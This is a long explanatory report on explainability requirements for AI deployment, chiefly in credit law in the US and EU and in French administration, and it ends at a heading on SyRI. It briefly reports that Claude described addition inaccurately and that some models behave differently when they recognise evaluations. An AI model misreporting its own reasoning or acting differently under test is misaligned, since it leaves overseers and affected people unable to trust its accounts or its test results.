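# Interpretability and explainability as conditions for deploying AI systems

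## What it means to make understanding a condition of deployment

Under some laws, company policies and scholarly proposals, an AI system may be deployed only once someone can explain its decisions or understand how it works inside. Credit law in the United States has required lenders to tell refused applicants why since the 1970s. Data-protection law, the approval process for medical software and the European Union's AI Act have since added related requirements, and some scholars would license the most capable models only if their developers could show that they understood what they had built. People use the terms "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" for these requirements but define them so differently that a system can pass under one definition and fail under another.

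### Why nobody can read a neural network like a program

When an ordinary program declines a payment, a programmer can find the line of code responsible, because a person wrote it. People also write the code that runs a neural network, but that code mostly prescribes arithmetic, such as multiplying and adding numbers and passing the results to the next layer. The output depends on numbers called weights or parameters, which no person chose. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over a huge number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. General-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeats a saying of Chris Olah, his co-founder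 at the AI developer Anthropic, that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

Having a neural network's weights does little to explain its behaviour. A few of the network's units ("neurons") each stand for one thing, but most respond to several concepts with no evident connection. By 2025 Anthropic's researchers had extracted more than 30 million features, meaning patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, from one mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose account *Contextual Trust* (2023) summarises, distinguishes knowing the rules that a system follows from knowing how its code realises them. Someone who reads a short program usually learns both, but someone who reads a neural network's code learns how the multiplication works without learning what rules the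 weights produce.

Secrecy is a separate and easier problem. Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of algorithms to corporate or state secrecy, most people's inability to read code, and the way machine learning itself works. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) takes up her analysis. A court can order a company to open its files, and an expert can read code for someone who cannot. Neither remedy helps when even engineers with full access cannot follow the computation.

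Explainability is the ability to give a person a usable account of why a system produced a particular output. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works, and for neural networks it usually means research on the internal computation. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify the internal parts that cause a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that branch, sets a fairly strict standard for it, under which researchers must intervene on the model's internals to show cause and effect, not just correlation. If they can attribute a behaviour to a subset of the network's components and connections, they call that subset a circuit.

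An organisation that wants explanations can also avoid the difficulty by choosing an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a scorecard with a dozen lines of points. Otherwise it can leave a complicated model unchanged and run a second method on it afterwards to produce a post-hoc explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) reviews the common methods. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near a single case, and SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Both are approximations of a kind, and they can disagree.

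### Three things a rule may demand

Suppose a lender uses a neural network that estimates an applicant's chance of default from 200 facts, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. One applicant's estimate is 13%. What explanation does the lender owe her, or its regulator?

The lender might owe the applicant the reasons for that one decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) argues that such an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. The lender can answer all three without examining the network's internals. It reruns the application with an income €4,000 higher, the estimate drops to 9%, and the applicant learns that income was decisive. To see whether race had a direct effect, the lender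 changes only the race.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also propose a way to measure this. For an applicant with data *x*, the model makes a prediction *ŷ*, and a separate explanation system produces a simple rule for her case, *eₓ*, which makes its own prediction *ỹ*. The explanation is locally faithful if *ỹ* and *ŷ* agree for *x* and still agree when *x* changes slightly. Anyone with access to both systems can count how often the predictions agree, so a regulator could require faithful explanations in a fixed share of cases, or only in certain kinds of case.

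The lender might instead owe an account of the system's general logic: which inputs weigh most across all applicants, where the cut-off lies, whose past loans supplied the training data, and for which groups the estimates are poor. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) distinguishes this from an explanation of a specific decision. A lender can provide the general account before anyone applies. *Transparency* (2017) mentions testing whether such an account has worked by giving people some inputs and seeing whether they can estimate what the system will do with them.

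Requiring knowledge of the model's internal computation is much more demanding. Changing the race on the form will not reveal whether the network infers race from postcode and shopping habits, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that AI systems can very easily reconstruct sensitive facts in this way. They propose that lenders collect the protected data and test for proxies. An investigator with access to the internals could also look in the middle layers for a pattern that tracks race, suppress it and check whether the scores change.

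A chatbot can more easily meet one of these demands while failing another. Its input is free text, so there is no agreed list of factors to vary one by one, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that explanation is most straightforward when people have fixed the relevant terms in advance. One can ask the chatbot for its reasons, as Anthropic researchers did with a simple addition problem described in the company's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 and correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Inside the model, they found that one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two then combined. A teacher would accept Claude's explanation, but it was not an accurate account of how the model had reached its answer.

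A description of a chatbot's general logic is less informative than the lender's. The developer can usefully describe the training, intended uses, standing instructions and known weaknesses, but nobody could predict from this how the chatbot will answer a given question. Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the model's internal computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

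### Who must understand, and what happens if nobody does

The right explanation also depends on who receives it. Developers need to find faults to repair, regulators need to check the system against a standard, and loan officers or radiologists need to know when to overrule the output. People affected by a decision may want to correct an error or contest the result. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for Canadian organisations, assigns technical explanations to reviewers, plain-language ones to affected individuals and summaries to oversight bodies. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that current explanation methods suit developers but are alien to people without experience of machine learning, though it insists that consumers should still get a rationale. A lender could therefore run SHAP on every application without helping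 applicants understand its decisions.

A requirement to explain an AI system has force only through some legal or organisational form, whoever the explanation is for. The main forms differ in what happens when no explanation is available.

| Form | What it requires | If nobody can explain the system |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A public authority approves the developer or the system first | Deployment waits |
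| Conformity assessment | The provider, or an outside body, establishes that the product meets the legal requirements | The product stays off the market |
| Duty to give reasons | The organisation explains an adverse decision to the person concerned | The system may run, but unexplained refusals break the law |
| Disclosure duty | The developer publishes or hands over information | Deployment goes ahead |
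| Voluntary company gate | The company's own policy sets a check before release | The company decides, and can rewrite the policy |

Licences and conformity assessments are preconditions that an organisation must meet before it may sell, release or use a system. The EU AI Act sets such a precondition for "high-risk" systems, which are those in a listed use, such as credit scoring, or in a regulated product. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) notes that only conforming systems may circulate freely in the EU. For the listed uses, the requirements apply from December 2027, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). A disclosure duty, by contrast, does not by itself prevent deployment, because a developer can comply by disclosing that it does not know how its model reaches its answers.

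A duty to give reasons formally applies to each decision after deployment, but it can also prevent deployment. A lender that knows it will be unable to give reasons cannot lawfully use the model, and Amodei cites mortgage assessment as a case where opacity legally bars adoption. For the most capable models, he prefers disclosure to a mandate because he thinks it is not yet clear what a law should tell companies to do.

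Voluntary gates matter mostly for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before release, a developer may carry out an alignment assessment, a study of whether the model tends to act against its intended values or instructions. This may include examining the model's internals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and describes such risk management as still largely voluntary. Anthropic's aim of having interpretability detect most model problems by 2027 is even less binding, because a research goal doesn't block a model's release.

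### Whether anyone can meet the condition, and whether anyone can check

A condition is satisfiable if developers or users can meet it with existing methods, and enforceable if an outsider can tell whether they have. The two properties are independent, and arguing about one as though it were the other causes much confusion.

A lender that uses a twelve-line scorecard can state its reasons exactly, and an inspector with the same scorecard can redo the sum, so a duty to give reasons can be both met and enforced. A lender that uses a neural network can also always give reasons, because a post-hoc explanation method always returns something. But an inspector can investigate whether those reasons actually moved the score only if allowed to rerun the model on altered applications. Without that access, the inspector cannot tell a true reason from one that merely sounds acceptable.

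The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output, and that the available techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions. A rule that required a full account of a frontier model's computation would therefore amount to a ban, whatever its drafters intended. By contrast, any developer can satisfy a disclosure duty, and any outsider can check that a document has been published. The document's accuracy is much harder to judge, because developers hold information about their training data and internal test results that outsiders lack.

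One proposed way around this is an understanding-based evaluation, which tests how well developers understand their model rather than how the model behaves. An examiner might, for instance, ask them to predict its responses in situations they have not seen, which would at least give an outsider predictions to grade.

### The case for and the case against

One reason to require understanding before deployment is that tests only show how a model behaved on the inputs someone thought to try. A test can confirm that a dangerous capability is present but not that one is absent, as Barez and colleagues observe. Some models also recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. Examining a model's internals might reveal what tests miss. Explanations also help the people affected by a system's decisions. A loan applicant who is rejected without reasons cannot tell whether the lender had her data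 wrong, what she could do to be accepted next time, or whether she has a claim for discrimination. Courts find it harder to assign liability for a harm when nobody can explain how the system caused it.

Requiring explanations also has drawbacks. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of doctors, who might make fewer mistakes if they explained every diagnosis to a colleague, but would also see fewer patients. The requirement can also lead an organisation to drop a more accurate system for one whose decisions are easier to defend, which exposes people to more errors. Barez and colleagues, who work on interpretability, think that waiting for complete understanding would postpone benefits and perhaps slow safety research. They would generally let developers deploy systems that meet rigorously defined thresholds, with exceptions such as high-stakes domains.

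They also worry about false assurance. If a team examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception, one may still be in the other 70%. Even careful work on tiny networks has needed repeated correction. One group of researchers explained how small networks learn a family of algebraic operations, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both explanations had missed something. A certificate based on the first explanation would have been premature without anyone knowing it.

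The most direct objection is that good evidence of performance may be enough. In two examples from Doshi-Velez and colleagues, passengers may reasonably not care how an automatic landing system works if it has fewer incidents than human pilots, and people trust encryption because of mathematical proofs, without an explanation of each message. But the researchers also see a limit to statistics, which cannot establish whether a lender's model made a mistake in refusing a particular applicant. Statistics can show that the model approves more men than women with other factors held equal, and they are the only evidence of some kinds of discrimination.

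## Consumer credit from 1974 and the duty to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and amended it in 1976 to require American lenders to give refused applicants reasons. The Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because some of an applicant's income comes from public assistance.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, summarised the reasons for the amendment in a circular printed in the Federal Register (2022). Senators reporting on the bill in 1976 called the notice requirement "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination. They expected that having to explain every refusal would discourage lenders from refusing people for unlawful reasons. They also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their chances and to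 be able to correct lenders who had acted on wrong information.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, applies the duty to any "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. For most consumer applications, the lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it can either include the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

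The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. It is not enough to write that the applicant fell short of the lender's minimum score or internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender need not give a fixed number of reasons, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit report to say so, but that disclosure does not replace the specific reasons. If overdue debts in the report led to the refusal, the letter must mention them.

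The duty is shallow in one respect, because a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". If it refused the loan because of the age of her car, it must write "age of automobile", even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a debt. The lender need not know the connection either, only which factors drove the decision. The duty therefore requires explainability, and interpretability only indirectly.

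The Act doesn't require a credit model to be approved before a lender uses it, but a lender that cannot give reasons breaks the law the first time it uses the model to turn someone down. A lender would have difficulty avoiding this by using an opaque model only to approve people and sending everyone else to a loan officer. Under the commentary, when a score neither passes nor fails an applicant and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

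### Getting reasons out of a score

A scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. An applicant who fails has usually lost points on several factors, so the lender needs a rule for deciding which of them were the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for that factor. One method uses the average of all applicants, and the other uses the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

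Suppose the pass mark is 95 and an applicant scores 20 points for credit history, 30 for income and 10 for length of residence.

| | Credit history | Income | Residence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 40 | 25 | 110 |
| Her shortfall against all applicants | 25 | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Average of applicants at the pass mark | 30 | 45 | 20 | 95 |
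| Her shortfall against applicants at the pass mark | 10 | 15 | 10 | 35 |

Credit history is her main problem and income her smallest when she is compared with all applicants, but income becomes her main problem when she is compared with people who only just passed. The order changes because people at the pass mark have credit histories 15 points below the general average, which they make up for with slightly above-average income. Her credit history is therefore less unusual among them.

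A lender that lists only two reasons could therefore send her a letter that cites credit history and residence but not income, while another lender with the same scorecard lists income first. Each would have followed a method in the commentary, which also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. So the "principal reason" for a refusal depends partly on which comparison the lender chooses, even when the model is a simple scorecard.

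An examiner can still check the letter once the lender has chosen a method. The lender cannot cite a factor that isn't in the scorecard or omit a principal reason because it is embarrassing.

The applicant may be less well served. Suppose she acts on the letter about credit history and raises that score to the general average of 45 points. Her total is now 85, and the lender refuses her again. If she had instead raised her income score to 45, the average at the pass mark, she would have reached only 75. She could pass by raising both credit history and residence to the general average, for a total of 100. But neither method involves working out what would have changed the decision, and the lender doesn't have to tell her. This problem, which does not come from machine learning, weakens the educational purpose that Congress had in mind.

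### When the score is not a sum

The arithmetic above works because every factor has its own points. A neural network does not assign points to each factor separately, and the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

A credit-scoring model might add 40 points only for applicants who have both a steady job and at least two years at the same address. If an applicant with neither misses the pass mark by 30 points, changing just one of these factors leaves her score the same. A lender that tested one factor at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although she would have passed with both. Post-hoc methods such as SHAP can divide the missing points between the two factors, but the reasons in the rejection letter then depend on the method's formula as well as on the comparison group.

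Regulation B contains no special rule for complex algorithms. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders still owed specific reasons when an algorithm's complexity prevented them from identifying those reasons accurately. It said the law applied equally to all credit decisions, whatever the technology, so lenders could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB added that a lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence.

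A footnote on post-hoc explanations in the Federal Register text may be the most demanding part of the circular. The CFPB noted that such explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must still be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". On this reading, a lender may have to give up a model if it cannot show that the reasons it gives are true. The duty would not rule out any model if lenders could simply use whatever list of factors their explanation software produced.

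The CFPB's circular set no test for the accuracy of an explanation and no limit on how far an explanation could disagree with the model. Lawyers at Cooley noted in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that the circular gave lenders no guidance on how to comply. A cautious lender could take the footnote as a reason to stay with scorecards, while a bolder one could run SHAP and check the explanations by its own method.

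### Naming the factor precisely

In September 2023, the CFPB addressed the wording of the letters lenders send when they refuse credit. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, and lenders tend to tick the boxes. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), published in the Federal Register the following spring, warns that ticking the closest reason does not satisfy the law if that reason is wrong. The lender has to change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason.

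The CFPB's examples show how specific it wanted lenders' reasons to be. If an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of what it pays. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender would likely need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought. The issue predates the current generation of models. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines partly because they used their cards at places like pawn shops and night clubs.

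Precision matters more here because the duty requires so little else. As the CFPB pointed out, a lender need not explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness, so the name of the factor may be the only explanation the applicant gets. An applicant told only "purchasing history" has nothing to dispute, but if the reason is "purchases at pawn shops", she can object that she has never been in one or ask whether the lender is penalising a neighbourhood. The bureau added that naming a factor does not make it lawful to use, since using it could still be discriminatory.

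### The withdrawal of 2025

Neither circular is still in force. In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB withdrew a large body of guidance, effective May 12 of that year, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars. The bureau gave three reasons. It now wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and made compliance less burdensome. It was cutting back its own enforcement, so it needed less guidance. It also thought that nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were generally not binding.

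In its withdrawal notice, the CFPB complained that much of the guidance had gone beyond the statutes, but its examples were about fees for account information and advances on wages. It did not argue that it had misread the law on credit refusals, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The withdrawal left the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary in place, including the requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors actually scored. The CFPB had issued the circulars as general statements of policy, which imposed no legal requirements on lenders, so the duty never depended on them. The main conclusion of 2022 follows almost directly from the rules that remain, because if every refusal needs accurate reasons, a lender cannot lawfully refuse people with a model that yields none. The footnote on validating post-hoc explanations now has weaker support. One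 can argue that a lender who has never checked its explanations has no basis for calling them accurate, but an applicant making that argument has no current CFPB guidance to cite.

Enforcement changed more than the law did. The CFPB announced that it would confine its enforcement to what statutes require, partly because other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. Applicants can also sue. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) counted 67 withdrawn documents and published advice to lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in litigation. A lender in 2026 therefore has much the same obligation as in 2024, but less reason to fear that the CFPB will check compliance.

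### Whether the duty changed what lenders built

A lender can keep a simple model, add explanation software to a complicated one, or constrain the complicated one so that each factor's contribution stays readable. The duty to give reasons has not kept machine learning out of lending. The CFPB wrote in 2023 that some lenders were using artificial intelligence in their underwriting models, sometimes with data gathered through consumer surveillance.

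The circulars contain no count of lenders that dropped or simplified a model because of the duty, and no results from examiners who compared refusal letters with the models behind them. They are evidence that lenders are using complex models under a duty to give accurate reasons, but not that the reasons are accurate.

The evidence that the duty deters discrimination, its original purpose, is also weaker than its long history might suggest. The 2022 circular cites the Senate report of 1976 and two appeals court rulings, from 1983 and 2004, for the idea that lenders who must explain themselves will be less inclined to discriminate. This is an argument about incentives, and the CFPB cited no measurements to support it. The argument is plausible for a loan officer, who knows why he refused someone and would have to lie to hide it, but it fits a statistical model less well. If the model penalises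 purchases that correlate with race, the lender can truthfully report those purchases as the reason for refusal, even if nobody intended or noticed the discrimination. The letter then gives the applicant a clue, but she would need data on many other applicants to detect the discrimination.

She would also struggle to catch an inaccurate letter. She will notice if it mentions an overdue debt that isn't hers. But if it gives her income as the reason when the model's decision was based on her shopping, only someone who can examine or rerun the model will find out.

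### What bank supervisors ask about models

Bank supervisors can do that, though their guidance on models is meant to protect banks from "model risk", the possibility of losses when a bank acts on a model's output. From 2011 the main text was SR 11-7, a letter in which the Federal Reserve asked banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. A bank that followed this advice would have known a good deal about its credit model before it refused anyone.

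On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced the earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new text as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance was never meant for nonbank lenders.

In its new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve still expects banks to test whether a model is conceptually sound by examining its design, assumptions and choice of data. It suggests that for some models, evaluating the underlying theory may be less practical than other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". So a bank may use interpretability as evidence that a model is sound, or it may only compare the model with others. Independent experts should challenge the model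 critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. When a bank buys a model from a vendor who keeps the code secret, sound practice still includes understanding its design, data and performance.

Parts of the guidance resemble a condition for deployment, since validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use". But a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation if it pays closer attention to the model's limits and considers controls such as restricting its use. The whole document is also advisory, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Inaccurate refusal letters would violate the law, so the duty to give reasons has a legal force that the guidance on understanding models lacks.

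The guidance covers conventional statistical models and other AI, which would include a neural network that scores loan applications. It excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, on the grounds that both are novel and rapidly evolving. Banks should apply their own risk management to these. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves. The agencies plan to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026).

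The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such exclusion. A bank that let a chatbot decide on loans would be outside the model guidance, but it would still have to tell every refused applicant which factors actually counted. The bank could not safely rely on the chatbot to identify those factors, since Claude gave an inaccurate account of how it did addition. It would have to vary the applications and see how the decisions changed.

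## Data protection and public administration from 2016

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Its general rules about personal data cover employers, phone companies and benefits offices as well as lenders. In the EU, unlike in the United States, an applicant who wanted to know why a computer had turned her down had to rely on these rules, and lawyers disagreed for almost nine years about whether they entitled her to an explanation.

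Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

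Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation that makes decisions of this kind to give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences for her. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from her, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks to see what it holds.

The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in Recital 71. Courts use recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, to interpret the articles, but recitals create no obligations of their own. Under Recital 71, a person should be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view, obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it. Article 22 includes all of these except the explanation.

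### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the GDPR would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs related to the prediction.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that no such right existed. They argued that the legislators seemed to have deliberately left explanation out of the binding list in Article 22. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to provide information when it collects the data, before it has decided anything, so that information can only describe the system in general. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences. On this view, the applicant in the earlier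 example could learn how the lender's model worked but not why it had put her risk of default at 13%.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, at a minimum to exercise her rights under the GDPR. They also doubted that explaining the system could be neatly separated from explaining the decision, since anyone who fully understood a model and had the person's data could work out the decision.

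If Wachter and her colleagues were right, a company could send everyone the same general description of its model, but if Selbst and Powles were right, it needed some way to account for individual results, which would be harder with an opaque model.

### SCHUFA and who makes the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle a more basic question. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores to lenders. It estimates how likely someone is to repay by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as those people did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms,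 but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how much each had counted. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it. This closed a gap in which the lender that refused OQ a loan did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score, while SCHUFA knew but denied having decided anything. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

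The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed a legal ground for producing scores. The only German law that might have authorised this regulates the use of scores rather than their production, and the German court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR. The CJEU left that question to the German court. Its judgment still allowed credit scoring with a lawful basis and safeguards, and did not make understanding the model a condition. But a scoring company that falls under Article 22 must also give people meaningful information about the logic involved, and the CJEU had not yet defined what that information must include.

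### What a meaningful explanation must contain

It did so in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

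The credit agency had told the applicant very little, and some of it seemed to be wrong. It gave her a score and said it had applied "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. The score showed very good credit standing, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had supplied no new information.

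CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the personal data it had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

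In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" under Article 15 of the GDPR, covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person. The judges reasoned mainly from the purpose of the information, since someone who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it. This is close to Selbst and Powles's argument. The judges also used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, although the recital is not binding. Later in 2025, *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* still called the right "implicit", which is true of the GDPR's wording, but national courts now have to apply the right.

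The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, and the person must be able to understand which of their data it used. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from this duty. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the same position on American lenders in 2022.

The CJEU held that a company cannot satisfy this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since neither is concise or intelligible enough. A specialist could use the formula to recompute CK's score, but it would probably not help CK argue with the phone company. By the same reasoning, the company will not normally have to publish its whole algorithm.

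Instead, the judges suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender in the earlier example could tell the applicant how much more income she would have needed to get the loan. American lenders don't have to provide this, so the refused applicant with the scorecard might learn more from a European lender.

A company can produce such an explanation even for a neural network by rerunning it on altered data, and the result shows exactly how the model responds to the change tested. But several different changes would usually have led to the applicant passing, and the CJEU did not specify which of them the company should report. The company could mention income and omit that a different postcode would also have changed the result. Like the CFPB, the court also did not specify how closely a post-hoc approximation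 must match the model.

### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence had been secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

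A secret formula therefore no longer justifies a refusal to explain, but it may still limit what the applicant receives. That limit matters most when she suspects that the explanation is false. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be complete enough for her to verify that the decision was based on it. The CJEU held that she could check her own data, and that if the agency's real profile of her differed from the one it had disclosed, she could see the real one and have the difference explained. It did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores or give her a general right to audit the calculation.

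The authority or court must do the rest of the checking. The GDPR lets supervisory authorities obtain all the information they need, so they could rerun a model on altered applications to check whether the stated reasons hold, but they would need staff who can do this. The judges in Vienna needed an outside expert even to specify what the agency should disclose about a credit score.

### France and the command of the algorithm

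France set a stricter condition for its own administration in 2018. The law that adapted French rules to the GDPR allowed public authorities to make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. Opponents challenged it before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether French laws comply with the constitution. They argued that a self-learning algorithm could rewrite the rules it applied, so officials would no longer know the rules behind their own decisions.

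The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), in decision 2018-765 DC, upheld the law but interpreted it strictly. An authority must have command ("maîtrise") of the algorithm and of any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person affected "en détail et sous une forme intelligible" (in detail and in an intelligible form) how it applied the algorithm to them. The judges concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

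The ban applies only to models that revise their own rules without officials' control, so it does not cover every system called "self-learning". For example, a model that a benefits office retrains every month on recent cases falls outside the ban if officials examine and approve each version before using it. But the office cannot lawfully leave decisions to a model that updates itself overnight and is used to decide claims the next morning without that review.

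A neural network whose weights stay fixed after training does not revise its rules in use. Its use could still be unlawful, because the Conseil constitutionnel understood the law as allowing authorities only to apply rules and criteria that they had defined in advance. Officials can define what a network should predict and which facts it may use, but training determines how those facts combine. The decision does not settle whether the officials' definitions are enough. The office would in any case have to explain its treatment of each claimant "in detail". Telling a claimant that she would have qualified with one more child at home may be intelligible without being very detailed.

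The French condition comes closer to a precondition than anything in the two EU judgments, because the authority must already be able to explain the algorithm when using it. But no regulator certifies this beforehand. A claimant has to appeal, and a judge may then require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.

The Conseil constitutionnel pointed to further safeguards in the law. Officials who hear an administrative appeal cannot rely on the algorithm alone, and algorithms that process sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, can never be the sole basis of a decision. If an authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without harming certain secrets or interests protected by French administrative law, it must involve a human in the decision or give up the algorithm. The CJEU would instead have a court weigh the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

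French law imposes some duties even when a human takes part in the decision. According to a parliamentary document of the Assemblée nationale, the Digital Republic law requires authorities to mention the use of an algorithm in the decision itself and, under certain conditions, to publish the rules behind their main algorithms online. A decree that took effect in September 2017, quoted in an amendment put before the Assemblée nationale, also lets a person learn which data the authority processed, where they came from, and which parameters it applied to her case, including any weights. An authority can easily list these for a formula that calculates a benefit, but a list of a neural network's weights would not help the claimant.

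### SyRI and a model that the state kept secret

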